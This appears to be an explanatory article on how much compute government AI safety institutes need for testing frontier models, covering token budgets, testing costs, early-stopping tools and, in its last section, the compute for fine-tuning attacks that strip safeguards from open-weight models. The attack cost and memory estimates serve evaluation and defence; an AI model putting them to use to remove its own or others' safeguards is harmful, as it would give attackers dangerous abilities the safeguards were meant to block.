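# Compute available to government AI safety institutes and regulators

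## The public bodies that test AI models, and what they need computers for

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, for abilities and faults that could harm the public. The United Kingdom and the United States both founded one in November 2023, and within months the European Union set up an office that also enforces law. Their staff try to find out, for example, whether a model can help somebody break into a computer network or make a weapon, and whether its safeguards hold against a determined user. Most of this work runs on computers, some of them very expensive, so how much each body can learn depends partly on its processing power, or compute. It also depends on the body's staff, its access to the models and its authority over the companies that make them.

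*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK body's founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, argued that the state should test advanced AI models itself. Companies did most of the testing of their own models, without a common standard, and no one outside, including governments, could verify the results. National security tests also draw on secret knowledge that companies do not have.

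### Two institutes and a regulator

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) grew out of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before their public release, with the companies' permission. The department wrote in 2023 that the institute "is not a regulator", that it would not declare any system safe, and that it would not be responsible for decisions to release one. The exchange of information with companies was also to be voluntary, and the institute's founding paper sets no penalty for developers that refuse testing.

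The US Commerce Department set up its own AI Safety Institute in the same month, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It too works by agreement with companies. Under President Biden, the leading companies volunteered to share details of their models with the institute, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026). President Trump's September 2026 safety pact with the AI companies is also voluntary, and his administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance.

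The executive branch created the American centre without an act of Congress, so it can also rename or reorganise it, and in 2026 the administration did both. The Associated Press calls the centre an independent division of the Commerce Department, but the head of NIST is also its acting director, and two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. According to that report, the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre about six months before. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that politics could influence the centre's findings. Others expect that closeness to the president would bring it more prominence and perhaps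 more money.

The European Commission created the EU AI Office in early 2024 as part of its own administration. The office oversees the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission demand access to a model and fine its developer.

When an institute tests a model by agreement, the developer decides which version it gets, for how many weeks, and how much use it is allowed. A regulator can insist on more, but a legal right to examine a model does not supply the chips to run it, so even a regulator with strong powers may have to borrow a computer. Conversely, an institute with access to a supercomputer cannot run a model on it if the developer will not hand the model over.

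### The third name of the American centre

The American centre changed its name again in the autumn of 2026. The Associated Press reports that the body, which was CAISI "until recently", is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its parent agency, NIST, uses the same initials. On 24 November, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), "NIST CAISSI" asked the public to comment on a draft document about uplift, the extra help a model gives people beyond what they could manage without it. The request is a small sign of activity from a centre that, according to the Associated Press, had stopped publishing its research, though the draft concerns method rather than test results.

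The exact date of the renaming is unclear, but it most likely happened in the two weeks after an executive order of 29 September 2026, and because of that order. This is an inference from the dates and the wording. President Trump signed the order, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to the text printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, it requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), has a modification date of 30 September, the day after the order. CNA was using the name CAISSI by 12 October.

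The new name seems to have very little legal effect. The order covers correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, and it leaves earlier contracts unchanged. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition of "SI", which is whatever the United States Code already defines as artificial intelligence. The president's science adviser is to propose new statutory language, which Congress would have to pass. These provisions give CAISI no new power over developers.

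### One model, tested in two places

Suppose a company has built a model with 70 billion weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. At first the company keeps the weights on its own machines and sells use of the model over the network. This is called API access, after the "application programming interface" through which one program sends requests to another. A model that outsiders can reach only this way is called a closed model.

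A tester at a public institute writes 100 tasks, such as computer security puzzles, and sends them to the company's service. The company's chips run the model on each task and send back text. Running a finished model this way is called inference. Training, which comes earlier and takes much more computation, is the process of repeatedly adjusting the model's weights until its output improves.

The company charges by the token, a small unit of text, often a word or part of one, that the model reads or writes. The tester sets a token budget, the most tokens the model may use on one attempt at a task. With a budget of one million tokens and ten attempts at each of the 100 tasks, the test can use up to a billion tokens. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the test costs at most $5,000, and the institute needs no AI chips of its own. But the institute depends on the company, which can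 limit the number of requests, filter the answers or withdraw the model partway through the test.

Some months later, the company makes the model open-weight by publishing its weights for anyone to download. The tester now repeats the test on the institute's own chips. At two bytes per weight, the model needs 140 gigabytes of memory. A common type of AI chip has 80 gigabytes, so answering even one question takes two chips.

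A rule of thumb gives the amount of computing. Inference takes about two arithmetic operations (FLOP) for each weight and each token:

2 × 70 billion weights × 1 billion tokens = 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP

A chip that sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly a fifth of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, needs about 700,000 seconds for this, or a little under 200 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). A server with eight chips would finish in about a day. Real tests can run several times slower, because a model generates one token at a time and the chips spend much of the time waiting for data from memory.

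A tester who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples to change its behaviour. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so ten million tokens of examples take 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about six GPU-hours, a small fraction of what the test used. The main obstacle is memory. Ordinary training methods keep about 16 bytes in memory for every weight, or 1.1 terabytes in total, so the tester needs at least 14 chips working together, though only for half an hour. Methods that train a small set of added weights and keep the original weights fixed need far fewer chips.

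### Three uses of compute

Capability tests, like the one in the example, measure what a model can do. The UK institute's founding paper lists among its concerns whether a model can help with cybercrime or with biological or chemical weapons, deceive its operators, copy itself or resist human correction. Such tests are almost entirely inference, and the compute they need rises with the number of tasks and attempts and with the token budget. A tester who reduces any of these may conclude that a model is weaker than it is. In 2023 the department was already describing evaluators' underestimation of systems as a research problem.

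Testing agents adds to the computing needed. An agent is a model set up to plan and carry out a task of many steps by itself, such as booking a flight. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that older methods check only whether the flight was booked correctly and so miss a serious mistake made along the way. Catching such a mistake requires reading the full record of steps, which takes more inference if a second model does the reading.

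In a fine-tuning attack, a tester trains a model further to remove its safeguards or bring out a dangerous ability, in order to learn how easily a hostile group could do the same. These tests matter most for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded, and the UK institute's remit has included open systems from the start. The tester needs either the weights and enough chips available at once, or a developer that offers fine-tuning as a service and permits this use.

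Independent research does not have to concern a particular release. The British department planned work on better evaluation methods and on safer ways to build models, including studies of what happens when developers train models on synthetic data or on the output of other AI systems. To isolate such an effect, researchers commonly train a series of small models that differ in only one respect. By the rule of thumb above, training a model with one billion weights on 20 billion tokens takes about 170 GPU-hours, nearly as much as the whole capability test, and training a hundred variants takes 17,000. Training the 70-billion-weight model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would take close to nine million GPU-hours. Research can use almost any amount of compute, so it is hard to say when a body has enough.

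### Four ways to obtain it

A public body can buy its own machines, which lets it decide what runs on them and when, and keep secret test questions on site. But it also pays for the chips while they sit idle, and has to replace them as models come to need more powerful ones.

An institute can seek an allocation, which is a share of time on a machine that someone else owns and runs. The main British example is the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a public computing service that includes the supercomputers Isambard-AI and Dawn. UK AISI has priority access to it. An allocation can provide far more chips than a small institute could afford, but the operator sets the rules on security, software and waiting times, which may not suit a test that must finish before a release date.

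Renting from a cloud firm is quicker to arrange. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the 200 hours in the example cost $600. Renting suits short bursts of work if the body has the money and its purchasing rules allow the contract. A large block of the newest chips can still be hard to get at short notice.

The remaining way is to use the developer's own machines, through API access that the testing body pays for or through model credits, which are prepaid or donated use. This is normally the only way to test closed models, and it is the usual form of pre-deployment access, in which outsiders test a model before its release. The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with the US road safety agency's crash tests, in which staff drive cars with dummies inside into walls. Unlike a car in a crash test, which the government has, a closed model stays with its maker, who may be able to see every question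 the tester sends. This matters a great deal when the questions are secret, so the British institute's founding paper listed secure methods to prompt or fine-tune a model with sensitive data among the tools the institute might build.

Whether a body has enough compute depends on which of these sources it has and what it wants to do with them. An institute with 20,000 GPU-hours a year on a public supercomputer and no model credits could run the billion-token test on the open-weight model about a hundred times, or fine-tune that model more than 3,000 times. It could not use any of those hours on a closed model released the same week, because it does not have the model's weights. An institute with $1 million in credits and no chips could run the test on the closed model 200 times, but it could not fine-tune the model without the developer's consent or train even a small model of its own.

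## How much compute a capability test needs

The example in the previous section assumed a budget of one million tokens for each attempt at a task. In 2026 UK AISI published measurements that put the budget needed for hard tasks much higher, at tens of millions of tokens and sometimes more than 100 million. A tester who uses a smaller budget may wrongly conclude that a model can't do a task when it only needed more tokens.

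### How an agent test uses tokens

An agent test gives a model a task, some tools and a computer to work on, usually a sealed virtual one. In a typical hacking task, the model has to find a hidden piece of text on a machine with a security flaw. The model writes a command, the virtual machine runs it and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. The attempt ends when the model submits the right answer, gives up or uses all its tokens.

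A test uses tokens quickly because the model rereads the record of its work at every step. Once the record is 50,000 tokens long, each further command uses at least 50,000 tokens, so a budget of 10 million tokens allows at most 200 more commands. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once. UK AISI's software therefore replaces the older part of a long record with a summary written by the model. Testers call this compaction.

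A model's results vary from one attempt to the next, so testers repeat each task. If a model fails all five of five attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it fails all ten of ten, that upper limit falls to 26%.

Testers can plot the results as a curve. For any number of tokens *t*:

S(t) = attempts that succeeded within *t* tokens ÷ all attempts

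If the score levels off well before the token budget runs out, a larger budget would probably change little. If the score is still rising at the end, some of the unfinished attempts would probably have succeeded with more tokens, so the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

In a July 2026 note on measuring ability, METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, accepts a score at one fixed budget if the curve of score against budget flattens early. If the curve keeps rising, testers need a measure that accounts for the budget. They cannot always report the score at the plateau, because some curves never flatten. METR also points to a weakness in curves drawn from single long attempts. These show what a model had achieved after, for example, one million tokens of a much longer attempt, but the model might have worked differently if it had known it had only one million.

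### Hacking tasks with 50 million tokens

UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes tests the institute ran with the security firm Irregular. Each organisation tested frontier models released before and during November 2025 on part of its own private set of hacking tasks. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps. Both older and newer models did better with larger budgets, but the newer ones made more use of them and could use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers in the field usually set.

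Raising the token limit from 10 million to 50 million let the models solve about another 8% of UK AISI's tasks. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded these tasks as failures.

The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, which is about 5 points per doubling over roughly 4.6 doublings. At that rate, the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5 after that another 100 million. Finding the upper limit of a model's ability therefore takes a lot of compute, even though a single attempt takes little.

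With a limit of 50 million tokens per run (one attempt at one task), UK AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 a run for easy tasks to as much as $20 for most hard ones, and a few tasks came close to $100. If UK AISI's most expensive run used all 50 million tokens, it cost at most $1.20 per million. At that price, $10 buys about 8 million tokens, so the average run probably used about a sixth of the limit.

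Irregular also proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the budget is so small that almost no attempts succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest point suggests an economical budget. That budget may be too small for a safety test, because an attacker with plenty of money might accept a higher cost for one success.

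UK AISI acknowledges that the evidence has limits. The tasks all concerned hacking, and the institute had too few attempts to measure success rates precisely. It also could not fully separate the effect of a better model from that of the software around it. It mentioned results from METR suggesting that some software engineering tasks might not show the same steady gains.

### Where more tokens help

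In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examined other subjects. The team, most of it at UK AISI, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on 398 tasks from five public benchmarks. Each model attempted each task ten times. In five of those attempts, but not the other five, the software showed the model whether each answer it submitted was right.

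The experiment's 23,880 attempts would have taken about 329 billion tokens if each had reached its token limit. They took far fewer because the software ended an attempt when the model kept submitting the same answer. On four of the five benchmarks, no more than 8% of attempts ran out of tokens. A generous token limit therefore uses much less compute than its size suggests, at least on tasks where models finish or get stuck early.

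The table gives the average gain between the largest budget that other testers commonly use and the largest that McFadyen and colleagues tried.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Usual budget, at most (tokens) | Largest budget tried (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
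| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

FrontierMath results differ widely between models, and the average rests on only 12 tasks, so one more solved task is worth 8 points. Gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because testers already give these benchmarks large budgets. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), a shorter account of the same research, reports that performance on software tasks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Most of that span is within the usual range for these benchmarks.

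On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, probably because a model cannot check its own advice in a medical conversation, whereas it can run a program or see whether an attack has worked. McFadyen and colleagues do not rule out that their software or grading method held the scores down. But on this evidence, giving a medical conversation the same budget as a hacking task would waste money.

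Hacking tasks needed the most compute. The team reused earlier results for ten models on 71 of UK AISI's tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. Even at the larger budgets, these scores are lower bounds, both because the models were still improving and because the team deliberately used simple software and did not tune it to each model or benchmark.

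A tester can also divide the same number of tokens among several shorter attempts and count the task as solved if any of them succeeds. With ten short attempts in place of one long one, the average result on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro it rose by only about 3 points, and only when the total budget was close to the maximum. Some of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath when their tokens were split. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that agents' solutions kept improving across four benchmarks and budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. After a certain point, however, extra tokens helped less in a single long session than in fresh, independent attempts. That point differed between systems and tasks, so a tester has to find it by experiment, which also uses tokens.

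These choices make published scores hard to compare. McFadyen and colleagues found no token budget in 42 of the 61 sources they reviewed on how other testers ran the benchmarks. A public institute checking a developer's claim may therefore have to find out the developer's token budget and then match it.

### How the budget changes the time horizon

A time horizon describes a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. UK AISI uses the 80% horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for a task that the model completes 80% of the time. Governments and companies use time horizons to judge how fast AI is advancing.

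In UK AISI's July study, raising the best models' budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased their time horizon on AISI's hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to roughly 14. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The larger budget also makes progress look faster. For models released over the previous year, the trend in the best horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. UK AISI had earlier used the smaller budget to estimate that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that trend were 60% steeper, the horizon would double about every 3 months, though the two estimates cover different periods.

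The measured rate of progress depends on the token budget because newer models gain more from extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models mainly solve harder tasks than their predecessors and solve them more reliably, while savings in tokens are less consistent. An institute that kept the same small token budget for years, so that its results stayed comparable, would underestimate the newest models the most and report slower progress than there has been.

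Larger budgets can make a test too easy. METR cites a UK AISI analysis that kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens because, without it, models solved too many of the tasks for anyone to calculate a horizon. Fixing this requires longer and harder tasks, which use still more tokens.

### From an hour's work to a week's

To estimate how many more, UK AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve it. The comparison covered 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. The points follow a power law:

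tokens needed ≈ k × (human time)ᵃ, with *a* between about 0.7 and 1.0

The constant *k* depends on the kind of task. With an exponent of 1.0, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice the tokens, and with 0.7 it needs about 1.6 times as many. A 40-hour task would then need between 13 and 40 times the tokens of a one-hour task.

UK AISI also gives a rough scale of thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. This scale is much steeper than the power law. If an hour's work takes 1 million tokens, the law predicts 13 to 40 million for a week's work. For a week's work to take a billion, an hour's work would have to take at least 25 million. UK AISI had not yet published the full analysis when it gave these figures, so it is hard to tell why the two differ.

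Other evidence is mixed. *Think Fast* (2026), which compares the time humans take on questions with the tokens models spend reasoning about them, found that ten times the human time goes with about 15 times the tokens. That is an exponent of nearly 1.2, at which a week-long task would still need only about 77 times the tokens of an hour-long one. The Last Ones, a UK AISI test that simulates an attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. By the power law, a 40-hour task of the same kind would need 50 to 60 million. But UK AISI also cites MirrorCode, a test by the research institute Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, and in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

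It makes sense to plan for more tokens than the power law suggests, because it describes the fewest tokens any agent needed to succeed, and a typical success takes more. It also leaves out tasks that no agent solved. Agents may have failed some of these only because the token limit was too low, which would make the fitted exponent too low. A billion tokens is therefore a cautious limit for an attempt at a week-long task, and many attempts may need far fewer.

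### What two tests would cost

Testing one model on all 78 hacking tasks in UK AISI's comparison, with ten attempts at each and a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, would take 780 runs. At the average cost of $10 a run, the test would cost $7,800. If every run cost $60, it would cost $46,800.

The institute then adds 20 week-long tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of a billion tokens per attempt. If the model reaches the limit every time, the 100 attempts use 100 billion tokens. The table shows the cost at $1.20 per million tokens, the price implied by UK AISI's most expensive runs, and at the $5 assumed in the previous section.

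| Test | Attempts | Most tokens possible | Price | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 hacking tasks | 780 | 39 billion | $10 a run | $7,800 |
| 78 hacking tasks | 780 | 39 billion | $60 a run | $46,800 |
| 20 week-long tasks | 100 | 100 billion | $1.20 per million tokens | $120,000 |
| 20 week-long tasks | 100 | 100 billion | $5 per million tokens | $500,000 |

The lower price is realistic for agents if the developer discounts text the model has already read, which makes up most of an agent's tokens. For The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues list a cost of about $80 for runs of up to 100 million tokens, or $0.80 per million if a run uses all of them. A new and larger model could cost several times more.

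The number of tokens affects the cost more than the price per token does. If a week-long task needs 50 million tokens, as the power law suggests, the 100 attempts use 5 billion tokens and cost $6,000 at the lower price. If each attempt needs a billion tokens, the cost is 20 times as high, whereas the two prices differ only by a factor of about four.

These costs cover testing one version of one model in one way. A tester may also run the model with its safeguards switched off, or repeat the test on an older model for comparison, and either would double the cost. Ten tests a year at the highest figure in the table would cost whoever pays for the tokens $5 million.

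An institute running an open-weight model with 70 billion weights on its own chips would need a little under 20,000 GPU-hours to process 100 billion tokens, by the rule of thumb from the previous section. A server can avoid some of this work by storing and reusing earlier calculations, but real tests also run slower than the rule assumes.

### Cheaper tokens and longer attempts

The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, according to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). The paper combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of the tokens that models used on three benchmarks covering science questions, competition mathematics and software. The software estimate is very uncertain, since it rests on 13 data points and is compatible with no fall at all.

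Over the same period, the cost of running the best model available at the time on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both trends can hold at once. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, so the best score costs ten times as much as before. Across all the models in their data, the cost of a benchmark run stayed level or rose. A single run of the software benchmark cost thousands of dollars for some models.

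A public institute mostly tests the newest models, so it faces the rising cost of testing them. Suppose its hacking test costs $46,800 this year. If prices for a given score fell fivefold, it could get the same score from a cheaper model next year for about $9,400. If the cost of testing the best models rose threefold, testing next year's best model would cost about $140,000. The comparison is rough because Gundlach and colleagues left out the newer agent benchmarks, which they describe as becoming prohibitively expensive.

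Evidence from 2026 concerns tokens rather than prices, and it also suggests that capability tests need more compute than they used to. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) reports that some frontier evaluations now require hundreds of millions of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that, on four of the six benchmarks compared, newer models used fewer tokens than older ones for the tasks they could solve. But the newer models could also solve harder tasks, which testers have to include to find the models' limits. Epoch AI raised its own budget for FrontierMath from 100,000 tokens to 1 million during 2025, and the later experiment showed that even 1 million was too few for some models.

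### Deciding when to stop

A tester can save money by running fewer attempts where the answer is already clear. Testers usually fix the number in advance, so a model that has passed an easy task nine times out of nine still gets its tenth attempt. UK AISI has released a free program, optstop, that decides during the test whether more attempts are worth running. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes how it works.

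After each batch of results, optstop calculates a credible interval, the range in which the model's true success rate probably lies. By default the probability is 97%. The program stops when

upper limit − lower limit < δ

where the tester chooses δ. With δ at 0.05, for example, testing stops when the program has pinned the success rate down to about 2.5 points either way. The program applies this rule both to repeated attempts at a single task and to a whole group of tasks. For a group, it combines the results of all the tasks while allowing for differences between them.

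Some results vary so much that the interval would take too long to become narrow enough. In those cases, a fallback rule stops the test once further attempts barely narrow the interval. If neither rule stops the test, it runs to its planned end.

Stopping early is most dangerous when a model succeeds very rarely, because the tester may be looking for a single success at building a weapon or breaking into a network. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop treats the interval as five times wider than it is, so by the ordinary formula for independent attempts, the test needs about 25 times as many attempts before the precision rule can end it.

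Pilditch tried optstop on nine combinations of scoring method and model performance, each with 200 questions (198 in one case) and ten attempts per question. He ran every attempt and recorded where optstop would have stopped, to compare the shortened test with the full one. Optstop would have removed between 57% and 97% of the planned attempts, 81% on average, and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 points out of 100. The reduction was smaller, 73% on average, for questions scored only as right or wrong, as most hacking tasks are.

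The experiment is a weak guide to agent tests. It used public benchmarks of questions and writing tasks, which a model answers in one reply. No success rate was low enough to trigger the extra caution, which Pilditch checked separately. He also notes that a test with fewer questions or attempts has fewer that can be removed. The 100 attempts at week-long tasks are an extreme case. If half of them succeed, the ordinary formula puts the success rate within 11 points of 50%, which is already so imprecise that few attempts could be removed.

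Optstop also cannot shorten an attempt, because it determines only whether the model should make another one. Even if it removed 57 of the 100 attempts, the other 43 could still use a billion tokens each. If a twentieth of those tokens are new text and the model writes 100 tokens a second, one attempt takes nearly six days. With enough computing power the institute can run all 43 at once, but it cannot finish any of them sooner, which matters if the model's release is a week away.

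Other methods try to avoid the long attempts altogether. *PACE* (2026) describes a way to predict a model's score on four agent benchmarks from a few hundred questions, for less than 1% of the cost of the full test. The predictions were off by less than 4 points on average and put two models in the right order about 85% of the time. That is accurate enough for a first look at a new model, but less useful for a safety test that has to distinguish a model that succeeds 1% of the time from one that never does. UK AISI is working on its own methods to forecast results at large budgets from runs with smaller budgets.

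*EarlyEval* (2026) describes a program that watches an agent at work and ends the attempt once it can predict success or failure with enough confidence. In trials on three benchmarks, it saved a substantial share of the tokens and left the agents' success rates and rankings almost unchanged. Optstop cannot save tokens this way. However, agents solved about 8% of UK AISI's hacking tasks only after 10 million tokens, and such a program would have to recognise at that point which unfinished attempts were going to succeed.

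## How much compute a fine-tuning attack needs

A capability test can miss much of what a model can do if the model refuses to answer. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the underlying knowledge usually stays in the weights, and further training can bring it out. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier researchers undid such safeguards with a few hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer, where each step adjusts the weights once. Even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

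A failed fine-tuning attack is still useful. If a serious attempt at retraining does not bring out an ability, the model probably lacks it. A refusal is only weak evidence that the ability is missing. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to closed models.

### Who holds the weights

A tester can copy an open-weight model's weights to a public machine and train them in any way the machine can handle, and attackers have the same freedom. According to *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by the non-profit research group EleutherAI of a study it worked on, methods such as refusal training could plausibly work only where people use a model solely through services that its developer monitors.

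Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service. The tester uploads examples, the developer trains the model on its chips, and the tester uses the altered model over the network. At an assumed price of $25 per million training tokens, 300 million tokens would cost $7,500. But the developer chooses the training method, may see the examples and can stop the job. An attack may fail because the developer's checks caught the examples, in which case the tester learns little about what the model could do without those checks. UK AISI's *Misuse Red Team*, a 2026 job advertisement, lists the defence of fine-tuning services among the subjects the team has published on.

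Outsiders cannot fine-tune some closed models at all. An institute can ask the developer to do the training or supply a version without safeguards, on the developer's terms, or it can attack an open-weight model of similar ability. UK AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Attacking an open-weight model may therefore give a rough idea of what the same attack would do to somewhat older closed models, at least in hacking, although developers may have trained and protected the closed models differently.

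### Memory for a model with a trillion weights

Only the open-weight case requires the institute to find a machine, and the size of that machine depends mainly on memory. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1 trillion weights, as Chen reported in *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market*. At 8 bits, or one byte, per weight, it fills 1 terabyte. If each chip has 96 gigabytes of memory, running the model takes at least 11 chips:

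1,000 GB ÷ 96 GB = 10.4

Of the 16 bytes or so that each weight needs during full retraining, two hold the weight and two hold its gradient, a number that gives the direction and size of the next change. The other 12 hold a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that steady the training. For a trillion weights this comes to 16 terabytes, so the tester needs at least 167 chips:

16,000 GB ÷ 96 GB = 166.7

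Both figures are minimums. A running model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and a model in training needs memory for the intermediate results of every example. The chips also have to exchange data quickly, so 167 chips in different buildings would not work.

Kimi K2 requires much less computation than you would expect from these numbers, because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Its weights include many groups, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. Chen puts the weights active for each token at 32 billion, about 3% of the total. The amount of computation depends on the active weights, but memory has to hold all the weights, because the next token may use different experts.

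An institute with 16 such chips could run Kimi K2, but it could not retrain the whole model by waiting ten times longer, because the chips can hold only a tenth of the data that retraining requires. Software can keep part of that data in ordinary memory or on disks, but this makes retraining much slower.

### Training a small set of added weights

Adapter methods avoid most of this memory. The best known is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. To a table of weights *W*, which stays fixed, it adds a small correction:

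W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

where *A* has only *r* rows, *B* has only *r* columns, and *α* sets the strength of the correction. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million weights. With *r* = 16, *A* and *B* have 131,072 between them, or 0.8% as many. Only these need the full 16 bytes each.

In *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of an adapter, with 40 million and 48 million added weights, on a model with 30 billion weights. At 16 bytes per weight, the larger adapter takes up less than 1 gigabyte, compared with 480 gigabytes to retrain the whole model.

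In the same proportion, Kimi K2 would need about 1.6 billion added weights, which take up 25 gigabytes. These and the terabyte of fixed weights still fit on 11 chips, so an adapter reduces the minimum from 167 chips to 11. If the training software needs the fixed weights at 16 bits rather than 8, the minimum is 22. A tester would want some spare memory, but two or three servers with eight chips each could be enough.

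A failed adapter is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a failed attempt to retrain every weight. Li and colleagues tried ten methods of partial retraining on three mixture-of-experts models, using harmless tasks in mathematics and in sorting requests by purpose. Average scores ranged from 39% to 68.5%. Even with a similar number of added weights, the average changed by about 7 points depending on where in the model they were placed. They conclude that the field has lacked systematic guidance for these models. The largest model they tested was about a thirtieth of the size of Kimi K2. A tester whose adapter fails may have chosen the wrong method, and ruling that out takes either several more attempts or a machine large enough to retrain every weight.

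### An attack with 305 million tokens

*Deep Ignorance* provides a real case that can be used to estimate the compute a fine-tuning attack needs. EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford tested whether a developer could make an open-weight model safer by removing dangerous material from its training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on a large text dataset and others on versions of it without documents on certain biological subjects. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents.

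O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. On questions that models could not easily guess from the wording of the answers, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models scored between 34% and 37%. Random guessing would score 25%. In a harder format without visible choices, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Filtering barely changed their general knowledge.

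The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. Each attack ran for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than in any earlier study of this kind that the team could compare. Two attacks retrained all the weights and two used LoRA. The filtered models resisted the attacks more than ten times longer than models with safeguards added after training. But they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, and no combination of safeguards withstood every attack.

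The amount of computing follows from the rule of six operations for each active weight and each token. In a model of this older kind, all the weights are active:

6 × 6.9 billion weights × 305 million tokens = 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

At 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the speed assumed throughout for one chip, this takes about 18 GPU-hours. O'Brien and colleagues report that the attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, but do not make clear whether that was for one run or all four. That is 34 GPU-hours a run if it was for one, or an average of 8.5 if it was for all four. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, assume it was for all four and estimate that a run that retrains every weight takes close to 10 GPU-hours, or $50. At their price, even 34 GPU-hours would cost only $170.

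Researchers interpret the result differently. In the University of Oxford's announcement (2025), Stephen Casper of UK AISI said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after more training. In the study itself, O'Brien and colleagues, including Casper, were more cautious. They wrote that 305 million tokens is not a large amount, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. Maiwald and colleagues treat the 305 million tokens as enough to restore what the filter removed, and conclude that somebody could reverse the safeguard for less than $100.

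That price leaves out the training examples. The public set of questions and documents used in this field, which covers biology and other subjects, cost over $200,000 to make. O'Brien and colleagues expect that good data for a real attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. For a model of this size, the examples could cost an attacker hundreds of times as much as the compute, so a public institute that wants to imitate such an attacker needs biologists more than a supercomputer.

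### The same attack on larger models
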